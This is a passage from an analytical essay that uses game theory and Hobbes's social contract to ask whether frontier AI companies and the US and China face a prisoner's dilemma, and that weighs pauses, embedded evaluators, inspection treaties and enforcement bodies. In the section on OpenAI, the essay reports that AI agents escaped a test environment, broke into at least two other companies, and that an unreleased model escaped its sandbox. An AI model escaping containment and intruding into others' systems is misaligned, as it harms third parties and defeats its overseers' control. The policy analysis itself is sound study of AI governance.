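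The signatories' comments were personal, and employees' payoffs can differ from their companies'. But Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to 凤凰网科技's *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* (2026), a Chinese report of an Axios story. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge could be enough to change behaviour in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

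Amodei (2026) went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, who would have access similar to employees'. Limits on speed would have to wait for the other companies, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination would need the government's help to be legal.

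*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Musk said that Amodei was "right". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman accepted that putting safety first would have downsides but thought it would be worthwhile. Hassabis had already said he was open to a pause that applied to everyone. Once Amodei had spoken, refusing might have looked reckless, so these endorsements are weaker evidence than the original proposal. Taken at face value, they count against deadlock among the American companies but fit the same games as Anthropic's call in June.

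Connor Martin, interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations article, says the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. This description fits an assurance game better, because in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma a company would race even if it had that assurance.

### OpenAI holds back

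OpenAI restrained itself before Amodei's September essay. In July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. According to 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), OpenAI later wrote that it had suspended the training and evaluation of its most powerful model in September and had lost some competitive ground as a result.

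If the training would have helped OpenAI against its rivals, suspending it fits chicken or a game in which restraint is the dominant strategy, and counts against a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The suspension would also fit an assurance game if OpenAI expected its rivals to become more careful in response.

But the August pause has a simpler explanation. It followed a serious failure that OpenAI needed to understand for its own sake, and AI agents that break into other companies can expose their maker to lawsuits. A company might have paused for these reasons even if it had no rivals or faced the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

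If a company shelved a finished model because it did badly in safety tests, that would be weaker evidence about the company's payoffs than a training pause, since it would delay a release but not the research behind future models. It would show that competition does not force a company to release every model it finishes, but not whether the company would use a rival's restraint to pull ahead.

### Anthropic's six weeks

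On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay that was closer to restraint in the game's sense. It had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next frontier system by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not ready. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to safety work.

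Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it better evidence than OpenAI's pauses. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Both could be right because Anthropic is continuing its research, so it could release its next model six weeks late and still reach later milestones almost on time.

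How much Anthropic gave up by delaying pretraining also depends on what it would otherwise have done. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would use the time for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a sham pause. The evaluators inside Anthropic might be able to settle this if they can see the company's training plans and publish what they find.

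Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. In June the AI researcher Jeremy Howard had proposed a much stricter version, quoted by Willison (2026). Howard argued that a company with the best model could stop the frontier from advancing by never using that model for frontier research, while letting everyone else use it. (Howard opposes slowing down, and offered this as a test for those who say they want to.)

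To pass Howard's test, a leader would have to give up its lead, which a company with the dilemma's payoffs would be unlikely to do. Fourteen days is a far smaller sacrifice. Lifland expects that if the rule applied throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the rule to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

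These measures are weak evidence against a prisoner's dilemma. They fit an assurance game if Anthropic expects others to follow, and a game of chicken if it doesn't. But a company that refuses to stop alone and then slows slightly may only be using up some of its lead.

Anthropic's delay could also reveal its rivals' payoffs. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI speeds up before January because Anthropic has slowed down, that would suggest T > R. If one of them delays a training run it was ready to start, and has no failures of its own to fix, that would be good evidence of R > T. If none of them changes pace, their payoffs will be harder to infer, because a company already working at full speed cannot speed up, and six weeks may be too short for a company to change its plans.

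### What the leaders' risk estimates imply

RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, reports that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of doom at about 15 to 25 per cent. With the values used earlier in Papenhausen's model (W = 1, D = 20), those estimates produce an assurance game in which the required trust is 28 per cent at the lower estimate and 15 per cent at the higher one. Amodei would face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma only if he thought a disaster was less than about six times as bad as winning is good, at the lower estimate, or less than three times as bad, at the higher one.

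T, however, depends on how dangerous Amodei thinks Anthropic's own AI would be if Anthropic raced and its rivals did not, rather than on a forecast for the whole world. A third commenter guesses that Amodei would put the risk below 1 per cent if his company reached superintelligence first. At 1 per cent, the payoff would be 0.79 for racing alone and 0 for shared restraint, so he would race even against restrained rivals.

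In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that AI risk has a fixed probability. He argues that the risk depends on how people build AI and that the right choices can make it "very small". If so, someone can estimate a high risk for the industry as a whole and still be very confident in their own company. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That belief would make restraint the dominant strategy, but he doesn't hold it now.

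RogerDearnaley uses invented numbers to explain why Anthropic won't stop alone. In the example, AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic hurries and wins, and a 60 per cent chance if someone else wins. If two racers are equally likely to win, joining the race gives a 70 per cent chance of a good outcome and staying out gives 60. Racing is therefore better than staying out when others race (P > S), but the game also depends on what would happen if everyone slowed down. If the chance of a good outcome were then 90 per cent, Anthropic would be in an assurance game with a required trust of one-half. If it were 75 per cent, Anthropic would rather race alone than slow down with everyone else.

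Other warnings from inside the industry are harder to use as evidence of the players' payoffs. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned in September that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed the warning. Their views may influence the company, but neither of them decides how fast it develops AI. Aumann's argument also applies to risk estimates, because someone who wants a rival to slow down has a reason to make the danger sound large.

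### Other reasons to ask for a slowdown

A leader might want to slow the race to stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his September essay. This motive explains Anthropic's call better than it explains the support of the companies that trailed it. But all four companies had an interest in rules that newcomers would find expensive to meet. A company with such a motive would have a higher R, because shared restraint would protect its position. It might still race if it could do so undetected.

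Fear of liability explains OpenAI's conduct fairly well, since its pauses came after its systems had caused harm or escaped control, but it fits Amodei's proposals less well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that new AI laws should not weaken companies' existing liability, and that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. A company looking mainly for legal protection would probably ask for the opposite. If fear of the courts caused some of the restraint, that restraint shows only that the companies respond to a sovereign, and we still don't know how they would behave without one.

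Public relations is harder to rule out, partly because Amodei says openly that responsible conduct benefits a company. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in those practices. A reputation for restraint can therefore attract talented staff, which raises the payoff from holding back when others do not. Because of this benefit, small, visible sacrifices are a poor guide to whether a company would make large ones.

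The timing of Anthropic's announcement also invites suspicion. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that the company had raised $81 billion from its share sale earlier in the month. In September Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had complained that Amodei was not worried enough to delay that sale, whereas Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's. Neither choice is strong evidence about the race itself, because a company that delays its share sale may have less money but can still train models at full speed.

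Karpf also objects that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for the embedded evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. This objection is strong if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game, evaluators could be useful without penalties if rivals believed their reports. Amodei now wants legislation that would let the government block unsafe training, including Anthropic's own. This is better evidence against deadlock than his earlier calls, because a company that preferred a joint race would take a real risk by supporting such a law.

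### Governments are not following the companies

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September. He said the United States was ahead of China, he wanted to keep it that way, and "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. He also said people were stoking fears of things that would not happen. Someone who thinks the prize is enormous and the danger small has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, or of deadlock if he would rather win a race than accept any shared restraint. His worry that China would catch up is also consistent with an assurance game in which he distrusts Beijing.

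A refusal to hold back can reveal more about a country's payoffs than a call for restraint. The United States gains if China holds back, whatever it plans to do itself, so it has a reason to sound cooperative. In an assurance game, announcing that it will race makes China more likely to race, but in chicken the announcement might make China give way. Trump's words are therefore some evidence against an assurance game, but only if he was speaking to Beijing, and he may have been speaking mainly to voters and investors.

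China's foreign ministry dismissed the companies' calls as "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. This response is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, but it is poor evidence against an assurance game, because nobody had offered China equal restraint. Amodei warned in his essay that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and he wants the United States to keep its chip export controls while seeking an agreement. A government could refuse a slowdown that preserved its rival's lead and still prefer equal restraint to a race.

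Amodei welcomes the channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed to set up. But players in any of the four games could want such a channel, since even rivals who prefer to race want to avoid an accidental war. He also says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence supports measures like embedded evaluators across the American industry. Accepting inspectors in its own companies suggests the US government takes some of the danger seriously. It does not show how the government would respond if China slowed down, because neither country has yet held back enough for the other to notice.

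Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

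Lifland's proposal would test the players' payoffs much better than another round of statements. A government with the dilemma's payoffs would be unlikely to pause, so Washington and Beijing would each learn something about the other from the American pause and the Chinese response. The test would use up part of the American lead, though, and StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The result might also be unclear, because China could keep going at first out of doubt that the pause was real, and American officials might then mistake its distrust for a determination to win.

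## Setting up a sovereign or an enforcement body

Even if Lifland's test showed that neither the United States nor China wanted to race, the two countries would probably still want someone to inspect them both. Philosophers have long doubted that people in Hobbes's state of nature could create such an authority. Setting up a sovereign seems to require that people trust each other, and people with that much trust hardly seem to need one.

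In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that if a great multitude could keep the laws of nature with no power over them, so could all mankind, and there would be "peace without subjection". But people who can't cooperate without a sovereign may also be unable to set one up. This problem is especially awkward if obeying a new ruler is itself a prisoner's dilemma, as *The Social Contract in Leviathan and the Prisoner's Dilemma Supergame* treats it. Each person would then do best to keep their own rights while everyone else gave theirs up.

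### Agreement and conquest

In a commonwealth by institution, people choose their sovereign. Each person tells every other, in effect, "I give up my right to govern myself to this man or assembly, provided you do too." In *Electing the Leviathan*, Mikelman (2014) reads this passage together with one from the next chapter and finds three steps. People agree to accept whoever wins a majority, they vote, and then everyone authorises the winner, including those who voted for someone else. Hobbes does not explain how anyone would get a majority if every voter were also a candidate.

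A commonwealth by acquisition begins with force. In Mikelman's account, a small one could grow when a victor spares a loser who promises to serve, the two then overpower a third person, and so on. The puzzle does not arise here because nobody has to trust a crowd of strangers. Pomona College's *Hobbes's Social Contract* (2018) asks why Hobbes has two versions of the contract when one might be enough. A likely answer is that conquest shows how a state could begin among people who trust nobody, while agreement shows that they would have good reason to want one. In the AI race, conquest would mean that one country had won, so anyone hoping to prevent the race needs the version based on agreement.

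Hobbes says the group that agrees must be strong enough that its enemies would not risk an attack, and must act on a single judgement. He says it must also last, because allies who unite for one war fall out once they have won it.

### Hampton's coordination problem

In Zenzinger's reconstruction, Jean Hampton answers the puzzle by arguing that people who face prisoner's dilemmas every day in the state of nature need not face one when they try to escape it. She separates choosing a sovereign from deciding to obey one.

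Suppose two people have already chosen a sovereign. Each would most like both to obey, and would rather obey alone than have both resist. The worst outcome for each is to resist alone, against both the sovereign and the other subject. Obeying is therefore the dominant strategy, and even shortsighted people would choose it.

This works because a single subject makes the sovereign stronger than a lone rebel. In a country of a million people, a sovereign with one follower can't deter anyone, so the first subjects are in the assurance game that *Assuring Cooperation* describes. The paper finds the same game in the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's account of officials. A legal system exists only if enough officials accept the same rule about what counts as law, and each has reason to accept it only if the others will.

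Hampton thinks the choice of a sovereign is a "battle of the sexes", a game in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Everyone would like to be sovereign, but would rather live under someone else than under nobody. Once people expect each other to back a particular candidate, no one gains by backing another, so the choice can rest on convention, like driving on the left. It does not need a promise that someone might be tempted to break, so people who would cheat each other in a trade could still settle on a ruler.

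People might choose a sovereign in several ways. One candidate could persuade another to withdraw by promising to give way next time, the candidates could negotiate, or people could hold repeated ballots, voting first for themselves and then for whoever seemed able to win. Zenzinger objects that all of these require people to think ahead, which the shortsighted people in Hampton's account cannot do. Mikelman asks whether people who stopped voting for themselves would back the best ruler or the one most likely to reward supporters, and prefers the first reading because it explains why an election would be better than a lottery.

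If Zenzinger is right, the prudent would have to choose a sovereign and force everyone else to submit. They must be numerous enough to do this, but not so numerous that they could have kept the peace anyway. In Zenzinger's example, peace is worth 3 and war 1, and prudent people recognise each other half the time. Zenzinger calculates that they will fight unless more than 60 per cent of the population is prudent, so a prudent majority could find itself at war and then impose a sovereign. But the calculation adds the chance that a stranger is shortsighted to the chance that the stranger misjudges you, which double-counts cases where both are true. Counting those cases once lowers the threshold to 50 per cent. The prudent would then never be a majority in a state of war, and Hampton would need a minority strong enough to rule the rest, which closely resembles conquest.

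### Choosing between two AI bodies

Two governments are better placed than Hampton's crowd to set up an enforcement body, because each has only the other to negotiate with. Suppose the United States and China both want a body to license the most capable AI systems, but the United States would prefer to lead it and China would prefer to run it jointly. Each values its preferred arrangement at 3, the other arrangement at 2 and having no body at 1. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

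| Choosing a body | China backs the American-led body | China backs the joint body |
|---|---|---|
| **US backs the American-led body** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **US backs the joint body** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

Either body would be stable once both governments backed it, but if each holds out for its favourite, they get neither. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each backs its favourite two-thirds of the time, and they fail to agree five times out of nine. Each government's expected payoff is then about 1.67, less than the 2 it would get by accepting the other's favourite. Alternating between the two arrangements would give each an average of 2.5.

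Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. In the example, China might therefore value an American-led body at only 0.5. The dispute over which body to choose would then disappear, because the joint body would be the only one that both countries preferred to having no body. Salib also thinks the United States must be ready to use the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal. If the threat cut China's payoff from having no body to 0, China would be keener on the joint body. But it would also find the American-led body acceptable again, which would reopen the dispute.

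### Who pays and who lets the inspectors in

A new sovereign needs people to police the streets and catch dangerous criminals, and everyone would rather leave that to someone else. Hampton thinks this is less of a problem than it looks. She takes an example from David Hume, which Zenzinger simplifies to three people whose land adjoins a boggy meadow that any two of them could drain. Each person does better to help if exactly one of the others will, because otherwise the meadow stays wet, but does better to stay at home if both will. So shirking is not a dominant strategy here, although it would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

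With only two states, the enforcement body may need both of them to function. Suppose they have chosen the joint body, worth 2 to the United States and 3 to China, and that funding it and submitting to inspection lowers each state's payoff by 0.6. Whether each state takes part depends on what happens to the body if one of them stays out.

| If one state stays out | State | Both take part | It alone stays out | Neither takes part | It alone takes part | Best move |
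|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The body closes | United States | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | Take part if at least 60% sure of China |
| The body closes | China | 2.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | Take part if at least 30% sure of the US |
| The body is half as useful | United States | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.9 | Stay out |
| The body is half as useful | China | 2.4 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 | Take part |

Free-riding returns when the body can carry on without a member. The United States then has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and leaves China to bear the cost. A rule that closed the body unless both states took part would remove the temptation to free-ride, but it would also let either state destroy the body by leaving.

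The example treats inspection as a burden like any other, which understates the difficulty. A state that admits inspectors while its rival refuses them may be the only one to restrain itself, and so face the same payoffs as in the race. The two countries could reduce this danger by opening matching sites to inspectors on the same day. Adding members makes free-riding more tempting, especially when the body has to punish someone, because each country would rather the others lose the trade that sanctions cut off.

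### Three proposals

American developers already have a sovereign, so a national body avoids the problem of choosing one. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal are pressing for a vote on a bill to create a federal programme that would assess and monitor AI systems. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Together, the bills would let the federal government detect dangerous systems and act against their developers. The embedded evaluators that Amodei wants governments to require could examine how a model is trained as well as the finished product.

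The US government has already shown that it can compel developers. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recalls that in June the government caused two of the country's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days. Passing a law is harder while President Trump opposes a slowdown. House Speaker Mike Johnson has also said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

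*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead an Executive Council and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored building.

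The treaty would also restrict research, which is harder to check because developing a better algorithm does not require a dedicated facility. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests staffing the verification authority with people from some signatory countries. An American or Chinese inspector might then have to report on their own government. Much as with Hart's officials, each would have more reason to do so if they expected the other side's inspectors to do the same.

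Against other countries, the council could use sanctions, visa bans and export controls, and could disrupt a dangerous project if these failed. But its two founders, the United States and China, could be made to comply only by each other. The council would therefore be something like a sovereign over every other country. According to the draft, the founders could not ignore those countries, because without enforcement there, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Hobbes's warning that small alliances do not provide security applies here too.

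Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, relies on a pause agreed by the same two countries. As Gan summarises it, they agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Each declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit the data centres where companies train their models. Gan uses a model to test a pause of this kind that depends only on each country's threat to restart development if the other cheats.

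The table gives the step most likely to fail in each game. The players are developers in the second column and the two states in the other columns.

| Game | Federal monitoring and shutdown powers | US–China council | Pause backed only by retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Passing the law | Punishing either founder | Catching a cheat in time |
| Assurance game | Letting rivals see the findings | Reassuring both founders before inspections begin | Reassuring both states on the first day |
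| Chicken | Deciding which company gives way | Stopping a founder from threatening to walk out | Making the threat to restart believable |
| Deadlock | Passing the law against the whole industry's wishes | Getting both founders to sign | Getting both states to sign |

### Whether inspection alone is enough

In an assurance game, inspectors could be enough if both sides believed them. Gan's model is a harder test because its payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. A country that cheats gets only 1 if the other catches it in time. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating if they catch about 32 per cent of it in time, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 2.5, no more than the payoff from complying.

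But a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time. Even if both countries spent as much on monitoring as the pause was worth to them, inspectors would at the start catch only about 49 per cent of cheats in time. That might satisfy a government that was sure its rival made the same calculations, but not one that feared a reckless rival.

Without a sovereign, inspection still relies on the other country to punish cheating, so its threat to restart the race must also be believable. The threat is believable in Gan's example because racing is worth 1 and waiting only 0.6. But Gan assumes that a race between both countries carries a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the chance were above about 53 per cent, waiting would be better than racing, and the game would be chicken. A country that discovered cheating would then do best to tolerate it, and its rival would know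 that.

Plan A's five-year pause may also be too long for this kind of enforcement. The limit in Gan's example is 19 months, and committing both countries to the same verified safety research would extend it to just over 25 months.

### Objections to a powerful enforcer

Licensing tends to favour companies that can already afford auditors and lawyers. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. One reply is to regulate only the largest projects. The draft treaty would not regulate training runs of under 10²² operations, which is 1 per cent of the threshold for its ban. Another is to give smaller companies a say, which is one aim of a new congressional caucus that Solender describes.

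Neither reply helps a newcomer that hopes to reach the frontier. Under a halt, the leading companies could keep selling their existing models without fear that anyone would build a better one. A government might accept that for the sake of safety, but it would have less reason to if the companies mainly threatened each other's profits.

A more serious objection is that the enforcer might become the greater danger. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke likened people who submit to an absolute ruler to people who avoid polecats and foxes but let lions eat them. Hobbes had already answered in chapter 18 of *Leviathan* that the worst a government does to its people in general is hardly noticeable next to the miseries of civil war. His answer is less reassuring if the ruler's AI is so powerful that nobody could ever resist.

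*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that its treaty would create some paths to authoritarian rule, but argues that the present course is riskier. The best defence of the treaty is that the council's job would be to prevent superintelligence, not to own it. This defence would be much weaker for a body that built superintelligence on behalf of all its members.

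According to Zenzinger, Hampton finds a fallback position in Hobbes in which the sovereign is the people's agent and does not need absolute power. An AI enforcement body could be an agent of this kind if it could inspect and report but not train its own models, and if members could dismiss its leaders or leave. These limits would make the body less dangerous but also weaker, because a state could leave just as it was about to win the race.

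### What a national body changes abroad

A domestic regulator could help the United States reach an agreement with China. The American government cannot credibly promise that its companies will slow down unless it can restrain them. With inspectors inside the companies, it could keep the promise and show China the records. This would be useful in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma between the two states it would prove only that the American government could stop, not that it would want to.

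The regulator could also slow American companies without waiting for an agreement. In one version of Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for a year and to 27 per cent if both do, so China's cooperation adds very little in that year. But if the leader paused alone for longer, the follower would overtake it. A joint pause could continue, and after two years it would lower the chance to 7 per cent.

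These figures are for the case where the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country safely reaches the most advanced level in the model. If the danger continues until both countries have, the chance of catastrophe after a two-year joint pause is 79 per cent.

The kind of rule also matters. Gan finds that if the follower keeps racing, a monthly limit on risk makes the leader's own AI safer but raises the danger to the world. Such a limit slows the leader mostly late in the race, when AI is most capable and the follower is close enough to catch up.
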